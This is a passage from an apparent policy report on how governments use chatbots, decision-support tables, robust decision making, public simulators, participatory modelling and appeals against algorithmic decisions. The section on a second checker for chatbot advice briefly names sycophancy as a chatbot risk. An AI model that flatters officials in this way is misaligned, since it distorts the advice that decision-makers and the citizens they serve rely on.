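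House rules allow AI to help write a bill but not to finalise it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that nobody it interviewed could name a staffer disciplined by either chamber for breaking its AI rules, and that most staff did not know what the rules were. Breaches come to light mainly when staff report a colleague or themselves, so the absence of known cases is poor evidence that people comply. Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced unannounced spot checks in her office, which could provide better evidence if other offices did the same and published the results.

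These accounts come from interviews with more than two dozen of the thousands of lawmakers and staff who work there, so they show what some offices do but not what is typical.

### First drafts and unapproved tools in Australia

Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian agencies between November 2024 and January 2025 for *The future of Generative AI in policy work*. Some described using Microsoft's Copilot to write the first draft of a policy brief, or using Copilot or ChatGPT to get an initial sense of an issue's risks and possible solutions. Others used AI to collect what ministers and parties had said about an issue. Agencies had also used AI, alongside manual methods, to summarise large numbers of submissions to public consultations.

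A public servant who corrects every error in such a draft may still pass on the AI's choice of options. If AI also summarised the consultation, the minister relies on the same kind of software to learn what citizens want.

Some public servants used AI tools that their agencies had not approved. One interviewee described working on a personal iPad and paying for their own ChatGPT subscription. Some agencies had blocked such tools on work devices, but staff could use other devices. Other interviewees described senior executives who pretended that AI was not affecting their work at all. Such an executive could approve a brief without suspecting that a chatbot had helped write it.

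Hart and colleagues recruited people who knew about AI in policy work, partly through professional networks and referrals, so the interviews cannot show how common these practices are. The interviews are also almost two years old. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has since promised that AI will not be the final decision-maker on government advice, according to the *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* page on APS AI Tracker, an unofficial site that follows such commitments. Under that promise, AI could still write a first draft for a person to approve.

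A survey that asked officials directly about unapproved chatbots would probably produce too low a figure, because a truthful answer could get them into trouble. A *list experiment* partly avoids this. Researchers give half the officials four harmless statements, such as "I have worked from a train this month", and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same four and a fifth: "I have used an unapproved chatbot for a policy paper." If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, then

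share who used an unapproved chatbot = 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3

or about 30 per cent, although no official has admitted anything individually. The method needs many participants. With 1,000 officials in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the margin of error would still be about nine percentage points. It also misses officials who do not know that the draft on their desk came from a chatbot.

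### What ministers disclose

The most detailed record of a minister's own use of AI contains only seven questions. New Scientist obtained it in 2025 through a freedom of information request for the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. His questions included which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium-sized businesses in Britain were so slow to adopt AI. The last question is the closest to a request for policy advice, because an answer suggests causes that a ministry might then try to address. According to Marsh, the government later rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

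Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has described much heavier use. He told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three of its own, thinks about the result and starts again, usually four or five times. If the chatbot adds that many ideas each time, it contributes 8 to 15 in total.

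When AlgorithmWatch requested the digital minister's prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. That could be technically true even if he uses them, provided the ministry counts only official accounts or tasks. But his thinking affects what the ministry does, whichever account he uses. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. Chancellor Friedrich Merz volunteered in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a planned pension law and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording", but he gave no details of the tool.

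British ministers' written answers are also narrow. In April 2026 an MP asked whether the science and technology department had used AI to help draft legislation or policy. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records the reply, which said that ministers had not done so in the past 12 months and that officials used approved tools such as Copilot across their work. Since officials do most of the drafting, ministers may still have approved papers that began as AI drafts.

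A May answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026) states that officials who draft legislation most often use AI to check and critique their drafts, and that a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text. This leaves drafters with more of the choice than if AI wrote the first version, although they may still defer to a mistaken critique.

Other governments and departments have answered questions about their AI use by citing their rules. British ministers, their political advisers and officials may use only AI tools that their department has approved for official business, according to a June answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026). Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish civil servants may use certain tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament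 or the media. The Australian interviews suggest that such rules are not proof of what staff do.

Some ministries could not fully disclose their use of AI even if they wanted to. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify information from AI. Without central records, the ministry would have to ask each writer of its policy papers to find out how many had used AI.

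Missing records also make suspicions hard to settle. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that seemed to be calculated by dividing the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from it, then halving the result. Several chatbots gave much the same formula when people asked how to eliminate trade deficits, and warned that it was far too simple. No one has proven that officials got the formula from a chatbot. The match is weak evidence, because an official in a hurry could easily have thought of dividing one published figure by another.

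### AI systems with official titles

Two governments have publicly given AI a formal role at a senior level. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The government said the system would analyse decisions as ministers take them and give technical advice. It did not promise to publish that advice or to record when ministers rejected it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system influences decisions.

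The Emirates is not a democracy. Hereditary rulers choose the president. An assembly can advise the government but not remove it, and only half its members are elected, by a selected group of voters. If the system were to settle cabinet decisions, it would displace the judgement of ministers whom citizens never elected. The case may show how a cabinet works with an AI adviser, but it provides little evidence about whether voters keep control.

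Albania, which holds competitive elections, has an "AI minister" called Diella. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the state's online portal, where it helps people obtain official documents. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his cabinet and said that it would gradually take over the awarding of public contracts, to free them from corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, so a human is still legally responsible for what it does.

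Diella's work on the portal is well documented, but Rama's announcements about procurement do not show how many contracts it has decided or whether officials could overrule it. If Diella chose the winning bids itself, this would be full delegation of case decisions rather than advice. A losing company would then need someone with the power to reconsider the result.

Rama's plan for parliament is closer to advice. In October 2025 he announced 83 AI assistants, one for each of his party's MPs, to track debates and suggest whom to answer. If all 83 ran on the same model, they could create the same false consensus as a chatbot shared by several departments.

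### When citizens accept AI in public decisions

Survey questions about AI in government can produce very different answers. In 2019, IE University in Spain reported that one in four Europeans would let AI make important decisions about running their country. Two years later, it reported that 51 per cent supported cutting the number of national MPs and giving those seats to an algorithm. Someone who dislikes MPs might agree with the second proposal without having much faith in algorithms, so the results do not necessarily show that support for AI doubled. Countries also differed widely, with 66 per cent in favour in Spain and 69 per cent against in Britain.

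An experiment published by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich in 2020 gives a clearer comparison between advice and full delegation. In it, 572 people in Germany each read about one of three ways to make European Union policy: elected politicians decided alone, politicians decided together with an AI system, or the system decided alone. Participants then rated whether citizens had a say, whether the process was sound and whether the results would be good.

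Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone, but they rated the process and the results no differently when politicians decided with AI. They tended to consider decisions by AI alone illegitimate. With three groups of about 190 people each, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more, so adding AI may still slightly raise or lower the public's ratings. The participants answered before chatbots were widely available, and people who now use AI every day may judge it differently.

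These ratings support AI as an adviser only if politicians still make the decisions. If the system's advice replaced their judgment, the arrangement would in practice be the one participants rejected, even if it were formally the shared one they accepted. To tell which arrangement they live under, citizens would need to know what ministers asked, what the system answered and when ministers went against its advice. German voters do not have that information about the hours Wildberger has spent using Claude.

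## Trials of tools that show trade-offs

If ministers published their chats with language models, voters could see what advice they received, but would learn little about the alternatives if the model recommended a single plan. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* warns that drafting advice with a language model can hide trade-offs that ministers would normally uncover by questioning officials. Several tools try to prevent this by showing multiple options and what people would give up by choosing each one. Such a tool might improve people's understanding of a choice without affecting what they choose, or the reverse, so trials need to test these effects separately.

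### Four transport plans and a Pareto frontier

Suppose a city scores four transport plans on yearly cost, traffic emissions, and the share of residents who could reach a hospital within 30 minutes.

| Plan | Cost (€ million) | Emissions (thousand tonnes) | Access (% of residents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle lanes | 5 | 80 | 50 |
| More buses | 20 | 90 | 60 |
| Tram line | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Ring road | 65 | 110 | 70 |

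In *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), one option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The ring road has the second-best access, but the tram line dominates it because it is cheaper, cleaner and better for access. None of the other three plans dominates another. They make up the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no other option dominates. Moving from one of them to another always makes at least one measure worse.

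To choose among those three, someone has to decide what access is worth. Suppose the city values emissions at €100 a tonne, or €0.1 million per thousand tonnes. Then

net benefit = access × value per point − cost − 0.1 × emissions

The table gives the result in millions of euros a year for three values of a percentage point of access.

| Plan | €1 million a point | €2 million a point | €3 million a point |
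|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle lanes | **37** | 87 | 137 |
| More buses | 31 | **91** | 151 |
| Tram line | 7.5 | 82.5 | **157.5** |
| Ring road | −6 | 64 | 134 |

Each plan on the frontier is the best choice at one of these values, but the ring road is not the best at any of them. Engineers can improve the estimates of cost and access, but they cannot measure how much the city ought to pay so that more people can reach a hospital quickly. *CONSENSUS Project* (2015), which mapped policy options in this way, notes that Pareto optimality is not meant to replace a system of social choice.

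Even the conclusion about the ring road depends on which measures the table includes. If the city added lorry delivery times, the ring road might come first on that measure, and the tram line would no longer dominate it.

*Learning to be Fair* (2021) used such a frontier to survey people about a public defender's office that can pay for only some clients' rides to court. Giving the rides to the clients they would help most produces the most court appearances, but may leave one group with few rides. Participants saw a graphic of this trade-off and picked the policy they preferred. To learn whether seeing a graphic changes people's preferences, researchers would also have to survey a randomly chosen group who had not seen it.

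When there are many measures to combine, nobody can draw up the options by hand. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, started from 31 measures that members of the public had suggested against AI-driven political manipulation. These allow more than two billion packages. A search algorithm looked for packages that did well on

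score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

where α, β and γ are weights that a policymaker can change. With equal weights, the algorithm picked a few cheap and popular measures. When harm reduction counted most, it picked a long and varied list.

Barnett and colleagues offer these packages as a starting point for deliberation. But they scored the costs themselves, with only moderate agreement among the team, and used a language model to estimate how much harm members of the public would perceive under each package. A policymaker who changes the weights still relies on those scores.

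### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

The transport table relies on the city knowing what each plan would do, but nobody knows how much water a river will carry over the next 50 years. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed *robust decision making* for problems like this. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails, rather than looking for the best plan for the most likely future. The parties can then debate whether those conditions are plausible and how much they would pay to guard against them.

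Lempert (2016) describes algorithms that search a plan's failures for a pattern simple enough to discuss. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and the pattern "low flow and high demand" fits 180 futures, 150 of which are failures. The pattern's *coverage*, the share of all failures it captures, is 150/200, or 75 per cent. Its *density*, the share of futures fitting the pattern that are failures, is 150/180, or 83 per cent. A more complicated pattern might score better on both, but farmers and city officials would find it harder to discuss.

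The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in seven American states and irrigates more than five million acres. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs its largest dams, used the method in a 2012 study with the states. It found that Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, was likely to fall too low if both the river's long-term average flow dropped below about 18.5 cubic kilometres a year and its flow over an eight-year dry spell averaged less than about 16. People who disagree about how likely these conditions are can still agree that the existing rules would fail if they occurred.

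People may disagree about what counts as failure. *Defining robustness vulnerabilities and consequential scenarios* examined hundreds of water users in Colorado. Each user's robustness depended on how large and how frequent a shortage that user would accept. A hay farmer might get through one bad year a decade, but a peach grower could lose an orchard in a single bad year, so an analyst who applies the same threshold for failure to both is making a value judgment.

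It is hard to tell whether the method has led to better decisions. According to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), the 2012 study used it to design and evaluate sets of responses to a shortage, so it did affect which options the planners examined. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* describes a later version that could assist the renegotiation of the river's shortage rules by 2026. The seven states still missed a federal deadline in November 2025 to agree on the outline of a deal. The talks might have gone worse without the analysis, but there is no comparable case to check this against. Even if the states know when the rules would fail, they still have to decide which of them should give up water.

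### How public simulators work

Robust decision making needs trained analysts, but anyone can use a public simulator to try out policies in a web browser. The British government published its 2050 Calculator in 2011. Users move levers, such as the number of wind turbines or the temperature of homes, and see whether the country would meet its emissions target. The UK government's *MacKay Carbon Calculator user guide* lists three current versions: a simple one called My2050 with 15 levers, a more detailed version with 45, and a spreadsheet with 160.

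En-ROADS, which the non-profit Climate Interactive built with MIT Sloan School of Management, does something similar for the whole world. Users can adjust almost 30 settings, such as a carbon price or the rate of deforestation, and see how the projected temperature in 2100 changes.

Tax-benefit simulators work from surveys of real households. The program applies the current tax and benefit rules to each household, applies the reformed rules, and adds up the differences:

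cost of reform = sum over households of weight × (net income after − net income before)

Each surveyed household's weight is the number of similar households it represents. If a reform gives a family £520 a year and that family has a weight of 1,000, it adds £520,000 to the reform's annual cost. This basic calculation assumes that nobody works more or less because of the reform.

Most tax-benefit models are proprietary or restricted, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Enhancing, localising and democratising tax-benefit policy analysis*. The foundation funds PolicyEngine, a free model with public code (Ahmadi et al., 2026, *policyengine*). The foundation's *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation* reports that government and think tanks across the political spectrum now use it. HM Treasury has recorded that it is exploring greater use of PolicyEngine alongside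 its own models. CeMPA offers a second open model of the British system, UKMOD (*Accessing UKMOD*), so users can check one model against the other.

Since the OBR is not allowed to cost alternatives to government policy, an opposition MP could use one of these models to do so. This would give the MP a better argument but no power over the official forecast. The models' widespread use suggests that people find them helpful, but does not show whether anyone has changed a policy because of them.

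### What people learn from simulators

MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026) reports on 949 decision-makers, including state representatives, foreign service officers and executives, who took part in 37 sessions with the En-ROADS climate simulation. Surveys before and after the sessions showed that they had become better at recognising that popular measures such as tree planting have little effect on warming and that carbon pricing has a large effect.

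Only about 32 per cent of participants, or roughly 300 people, completed both surveys. If the others learned nothing, the average gain across all participants was about a third of the reported gain. The simulator was also only part of the session, which included a facilitator and a lot of discussion. A quarter of the interviewed participants said that talking with others had influenced what they learned or planned to do.

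A randomised experiment in Germany tested En-ROADS without the facilitator. For eight minutes, 249 students at a distance-learning university either used the simulator or studied two screenshots from it, one of which showed a way to limit warming to 1.5°C. Those who used the simulator rated carbon pricing higher and subsidies for renewable energy lower. They also felt much more able to judge climate policies with the help of such tools. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated nine real proposals from a UN climate conference and the German government's coalition agreement, though the experiment was too small to detect minor effects.

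The simulator's users also gave taxes on fossil fuels lower ratings, although a carbon price is largely a tax on fossil fuels. The lower ratings may be justified, since a tax on coal alone can push power companies towards gas. They may also reflect how the toolmakers divided policies into separate controls. A test that counts the simulator's answers as correct cannot distinguish learning about the climate from learning how the simulator works.

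Simulators may also give people too much to look at. The earlier version of *My2050* had 14 levers with four positions each, allowing about 268 million combinations. In *Are Interactive Web-Tools for Environmental Scenario Visualization Worth the Effort?*, Xexakis and Trutnevyte (2019) tested whether such freedom helps. They randomly gave 313 Swiss adults either an interactive tool for planning the country's electricity supply in 2035 or four fixed scenarios from the same tool, each with a short description. Everyone then answered seven true-or-false questions and could still consult the website while doing so.

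People who saw the four scenarios answered 4.03 questions correctly on average, and people who used the interactive tool answered 3.54. The tool users gave more wrong answers (2.10 against 1.57) but did not say "don't know" more often, and they reported almost the same understanding and trust as the other group. A minister who misread such a tool might therefore not feel confused.

The quiz partly tested how quickly people could find an answer. Those with fixed scenarios had to look across four pictures, while the others had to build a scenario for each question. Neither group averaged much more than six minutes on the website. Officials who use a simulator for weeks might benefit more from it, but four well-chosen scenarios look better for a short briefing.

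### What people choose after using simulators

Whoever chooses those four scenarios has some influence over the result. Demski, Spence and Pidgeon, in *Effects of exemplar scenarios on public preferences for energy futures*, had 1,800 people in Britain use My2050 starting with every lever at its lowest setting. Another 204 started from a "high-technology" future with a lot of nuclear power and carbon capture, and 210 from a "low-carbon living" future with more wind power and less energy use. All of them could move the levers freely, as long as they met the emissions target.

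People's final choices leaned towards the future they started with. Those who began with the high-technology future kept more nuclear power, carbon capture and biofuels than the others. They were about as happy with the result as everyone else, so asking whether they liked their plan would not have revealed the influence. People who began with a ready-made future also spent less time on the tool.

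Some preferences depended less on the starting point. All three groups chose high levels of renewable energy and energy efficiency, even though the high-technology future met the target without renewables. Demski and colleagues recommend using several contrasting scenarios to find out which preferences hold when the starting point changes. This takes few resources, and it would also work for a ministry presenting options to its minister.

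Changing the starting point does not remove the tool's limits on what users can choose. Users of My2050 could hardly reach the target without some biofuels, so their plans included biofuels whether they liked them or not. A minister would be wrong to take these plans as evidence that the public supports biofuels. Bauer describes models as devices that help create the realities that policymakers deal with, and this is a small example. Citizens could catch some of these limits if they helped build the simulator.

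The government had hoped to learn about public opinion from My2050. The official evaluation, *Evaluation and learning from the 2050 public engagement programme* (Comber and Sheikh, 2011), reports that it had about 50,000 users and more than 10,000 submitted plans in 26 days. But players tended to know or care more about climate change than the general population did. The developers had also dropped a planned feature for players to discuss their plans with each other. *Carbon reduction scenarios for 2050* concludes that the approach would need much more evaluation and redesign to be more than "a very limited test of opinion".

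There is less evidence about what people do after using a simulator. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) draws on more than 1,200 people who had played a climate role-playing game with En-ROADS. Many said the game had led them to take action on climate change. People who enjoyed the game may overstate its influence, and some would have acted anyway.

*The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* compared the tweets of 140 policymakers who had used the simulator with those of 447 who had not. Users tweeted more about the urgency of climate change and about effective policies. However, they had chosen to take part, and policymakers who did so tended to tweet more about climate change in general.

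A smaller comparison shows why that matters. In the three months before their session, about 3.22 per cent of users' tweets concerned climate change, and in the three months after, 2.86 per cent did. For a control group over the same periods, the figures were 2.13 and 2.25 per cent. Users tweeted about the subject more than the others after the session, but they had done so before it too. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

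(2.86 − 3.22) − (2.25 − 2.13) = −0.48 percentage points

This is small enough to be due to chance. Both results can be right, because people can change what they write about climate change without writing about it more often. Neither comparison covers how the policymakers voted.

Organisers could run a stronger test by giving half of the interested legislators a session now and the other half a session next year, then comparing the two groups' amendments and votes from the period between the sessions.

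### Several models side by side

Everyone who uses a simulator relies on the same model, which may be wrong. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Katriona Shea and colleagues asked teams of modellers to assess the same four reopening plans for a medium-sized American county. The 17 models gave different estimates of how many people would fall ill, but largely the same ranking of the plans by number of infections. In the models, no intermediate plan offered nearly all the health benefits of closure with few of its drawbacks. A county official could therefore rely on the ranking without knowing which model was right, but would still have to decide how many infections to accept in return for open workplaces.

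Lace Padilla and colleagues tested charts of forecast COVID-19 deaths on 1,299 people. Trust rose as the charts included more forecasts, then levelled off at between six and nine. But people most trusted simpler charts, such as one with a single line or a shaded 95 per cent range. The shaded range was also the most likely to make them predict the trend wrongly. An agency that chose the charts the public trusted most might therefore choose a misleading one.

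Policymakers may read such charts differently. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked more than 200 negotiators and other policymakers how much the world would warm by 2100. The researchers then showed them climate models' forecasts in one of three randomly chosen formats and asked again. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs, but they moved their estimates closer to the forecasts when they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range. The format made no difference to a group of business students, so a test on the public might have missed this effect. The experiment measured only beliefs, and nobody knows whether the charts affected anyone's position in the negotiations.

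Advisers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a numerical range around a figure such as the unemployment rate reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

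Ranges and probabilities can also improve decisions. In an experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, students decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads unsalted in a freeze cost $6,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of a freeze exceeded 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Students who saw the probability of a freeze made better decisions than students who saw only a forecast temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. However, the students had clear costs and many nights to practise, which a minister in a pandemic does not have.

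### Sensitivity auditing and pathway maps

Several models can share the same mistake, so someone also has to examine the assumptions. *Sensitivity analysis*, which Edeling and colleagues applied to Imperial's epidemic model, measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Analysts often change one input at a time, which can make a result look safer than it is. In the river town, the €40 million barrier would save €2 million a year for 25 years, or €50 million. If it saves only €1.7 million a year, the total falls to €42.5 million. If it instead lasts only 21 years, the total falls to €42 million. Either way, the barrier still saves more than it costs, but if both happen, it saves only €35.7 million, which is less than its cost.

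*Sensitivity auditing*, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed in 2013, extends the check to the people and purposes behind the model. Its seven rules include looking for mathematics used to impress and for unstated assumptions, and checking whether the modellers understated the uncertainty in their inputs to make the output look precise. Auditors must also ask whether the model addresses the right question.

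Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres had earlier examined the sensitivity analysis that the Stern Review's team used to answer critics such as Nordhaus. They argued that the analysis did not support the Review's conclusions, because plausible inputs gave such a wide range of losses from climate change. An audit like this can stop a minister from relying on a falsely precise figure, but it does not supply a better one. The published audits are case studies, so they show what auditors can find in a model but not how often governments act on the findings.

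Edenhofer and Kowarsch want advisers to map whole policy pathways. For the government that hoped to keep warming below 2°C, one pathway might rely on bioenergy, another on nuclear power and a third on using less energy. The map would describe each pathway's costs, its side effects and the values that might lead someone to choose it. Unlike the transport table, the map is meant to change as people discover what they care about. If a side effect such as higher food prices led the government to revise its goals, the advisers would redraw the map.

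The closest thing to a real trial is the IPCC's 2014 report on reducing emissions, which Edenhofer co-chaired and which compared many routes to the same temperature targets. Governments must approve the summary of such a report line by line, and in Berlin they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Some governments evidently feared that the grouping would count against them in later negotiations. Voters benefit from seeing who has contributed most to a problem, even when governments would rather not show it, so the people who commission a report should not have the last word on what it contains.

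### When uncertainty becomes a reason to wait

Admitting uncertainty also helps people who oppose action. In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz advised American Republicans to make the lack of scientific certainty a central issue in the global warming debate. A chart with 17 different forecasts would have helped them do that.

A threshold for action makes this tactic harder to use. The town that could prevent a €100 million flood with a €20 million barrier should build if the probability of the flood exceeds 0.20. If hydrologists put the probability between 0.25 and 0.40, they are quite uncertain, but the town should build at any probability in that range. More research would be a reason to wait only if it could lower the estimate below 0.20.

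Sometimes waiting is reasonable. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30. The average is 0.20, so the town expects to lose €20 million whether it builds or not. If a study could reveal the true figure first, the town would build only if it was 0.30. Its expected loss would be

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = €15 million

The study is therefore worth up to €5 million. The council should wait for the result if the study's price plus the expected cost of the extra flood risk while waiting is less than that. Otherwise, a councillor who still wants to wait needs another reason.

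## Trials of procedures for challenging a model

A council can use a table of options to see what it would give up by choosing one plan over another, but a resident who thinks the table is wrong needs a way to get it corrected. She might help build the model, press officials to check how they use it, or appeal against a decision that relied on it. Her influence depends on when she gets involved and whether anyone has to answer her.

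### Residents who helped build a flood model

Pickering, a market town in North Yorkshire, has flooded for centuries. In 2001 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, proposed building walls along the stream that runs through the town. Its consultants also simulated two reservoirs upstream, but in 2003 they considered walls the only option that would reduce the risk enough. The walls were too expensive, and residents disagreed sharply about whether they would work.

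In September 2007 university researchers, including the flood modellers Stuart Lane and Nick Odoni, began meeting with eight local people to study the problem together. *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes how these meetings changed the model. Lane and Odoni had planned to use a detailed simulation called CRUM2D to test whether land that soaked up more rain would reduce floods. At the second meeting the group corrected the official flood maps from memory and marked possible places to hold water back. They became interested in bunds, low dams that let a stream's normal flow through but store the excess during a flood.

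CRUM2D could not represent bunds. The modellers adapted a much simpler program, which they had written as a teaching aid, so that the group could place bunds on a map and see how much water reached the town. After trying this at the third meeting, they dropped CRUM2D and developed the simple program instead. Residents also corrected the evidence when the consultants' reports cast doubt on the new model's estimate of the 2007 flood. They knew that a farmer had altered the stretch of river on which the official figures were based.

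The residents could therefore change the question, the model and the data, but they had no formal power over what the Environment Agency built. The agency still took up the idea. The residents and researchers, who called themselves the Ryedale Flood Research Group, reported that an agency manager called their work "very much a catalyst" for a successful bid for government money. The district council agreed to spend £800,000 on embankments.

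The group had suggested a few small bunds, but the final scheme had a single large one, along with tree planting and more than 100 dams made of logs and branches. *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* (Nisbet, Roe and colleagues, 2015) reports a prediction that the scheme would cut the town's yearly chance of flooding from 25 per cent to 4 per cent or less. Forest Research's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* estimates that the scheme lowered a flood peak at Christmas 2015 by 15 to 20 per cent, and says it probably kept water out of a few homes and a museum. About half of the reduction in the peak came from the bund.

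The evidence that residents changed the model is strong, because the researchers recorded each meeting. Their effect on the decision is harder to judge. After the 2007 floods, a national review called for projects that work with natural processes, and the government offered money for them just as the group was finishing. Most of the account also comes from people who took part. The eight residents were volunteers who represented only themselves, and other people still had to agree to the scheme. The partners planted only 29 of the 80 hectares of streamside and floodplain woodland they had aimed for, partly for landowners' financial reasons.

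### Conditions for simulating people

Luo and colleagues want similar participation when a government simulates people instead of rivers. They propose three preconditions for simulations in which language models play members of the public:

1. Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings.
2. Do not simulate a population without its participation.
3. Do not simulate without accountability.

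Suppose a city wants to simulate how tenants would respond to a cut in housing benefit. Under the second precondition, tenants would help choose the scenarios and the outcomes before anyone built the model. They would later see the results in plain language and could formally dispute them. Under the third, the record would name the person responsible for each important choice, and the city would not control the checks on a simulation it had commissioned.

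In principle, this gives the tenants a great deal of power, especially because Luo and colleagues would count any mismatch between the simulation and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. That goes too far, because tenants have a stake in the answer and may honestly expect to move if their benefit falls, even when records from an earlier cut show that few did. A mismatch is a good reason to investigate, but either the simulation or the reports could be wrong.

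Participation can also harm the people who take part. Luo and colleagues warn that a government could use a simulation of immigrants to design better services or to plan more effective deportations. Immigrants who helped make the simulation accurate would have helped with both, so they would also need some say over its later uses. The preconditions come from a short position paper, and nobody appears to have tested them.

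### A second checker for chatbot advice

Civil servants who ask a chatbot for advice have no chance to help build it, so they can only challenge it while using it. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, by Helming and Marsh (AlgorithmWatch, 2026), sets out a procedure for this. The first step is to decide whether the chatbot could affect the goals, the options or the justification for a recommendation. If so, the team names an owner, who answers for how the chatbot influenced the work, and a second person as checker. Both learn about risks such as sycophancy. The owner then challenges the chatbot's answers and keeps a short record of what they accepted, changed or rejected. The checker reviews this record and can send the work back.

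The worked example follows Alex, a fictional transport official drafting a brief for a minister on city-centre traffic. Before opening the chatbot, Alex lists the affected groups and what each wants. The chatbot first recommends congestion pricing because it is efficient. When Alex asks how to limit costs for commuters on low incomes, it recommends more public transport. Alex and a colleague then ask for several ranked options and sources for each of the other groups, and mark every idea they added after using the chatbot. They also ask for criticisms of their shortlist and send its most important claims to analysts, including the claim that congestion pricing cuts peak traffic by 15 to 25 per cent.

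Alex's manager, Morgan, still thinks the chatbot may have influenced the shortlist too much. Morgan plans to ask a group of experts for their own proposals before showing them Alex's. The team later reviews six briefs and finds that chatbots usually start with congestion pricing and mention retailers and disability groups only when someone asks about them.

Only people inside the ministry can make a challenge. Morgan can reject the brief, but a disabled commuter has no right to see the record or demand a further review. If the record were published with the brief, she could at least see whether anyone had considered her.

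No known trial has tested whether the procedure improves advice. Listing the affected groups first resembles the method that worked best in Green and Chen's experiments, which was to have people make their own estimate before seeing a risk score. Varying the prompts may help less than it seems to, because a chatbot can leave out the same option every time. Morgan's plan for the experts deals with this problem better. Officials under time pressure could also ask a chatbot to write the record.

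A ministry could test this procedure by randomly assigning 30 briefs to it and 30 to its normal one. Independent experts would list the serious options for each brief, then count how many the officials had missed. The ministry would also need to record the extra hours, because officials would soon drop a procedure that added two days to every brief.

The CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) address similar concerns more broadly. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) want policymakers to check a model's output against original sources, name a person accountable for the work, and consult other sources about groups that the model under-represents. They also want institutions to stay able to do the work without a model. Otherwise officials may eventually have too little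 practice to notice a bad draft.

Under CRAFT, policymakers would also disclose how they used a language model, in more detail if it contributed to the substance of a policy than if it only corrected the grammar. Disclosure could help outsiders object, but the principles do not require anyone to respond to objections. No known study has tested the principles' effect.

### Appeals against decisions

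A claimant usually learns about a score only after it has counted against her. An appeal gives her more power than a comment on a draft, provided someone independent can reverse the decision. In Amsterdam, cars with cameras scan number plates to find drivers who have not paid for parking. A driver has six weeks to appeal against a fine and can see the photographs online. If the photographs show she was unloading, her case is fairly easy to make.

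Welfare decisions are harder to challenge. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 challenges to AI systems, from complaints and lawsuits to protests. In Idaho, people receiving care under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, sued over cuts caused by a budgeting formula. The state called the formula a trade secret. The claimants argued that they had no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts, and in 2017 a court ordered the state to replace the formula. Idaho had still not fully introduced the replacement in 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began.

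Other challenges succeeded within a year, including those to England's exam grades and to Stanford University's system for allocating COVID-19 vaccines. In these cases the harm was immediate, people knew which institution was responsible, and that institution could easily switch to an alternative. Pi and colleagues looked for well-documented cases, mostly ones that had attracted publicity, so their collection shows how institutions resist challenges but not how often ordinary appeals work.

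A successful appeal may also help only the person who brought it, as happened under Robodebt, when nobody published the tribunal's decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any changes to the rules that followed. With such a register, a lawyer could have shown that Robodebt's mistakes came from the formula.

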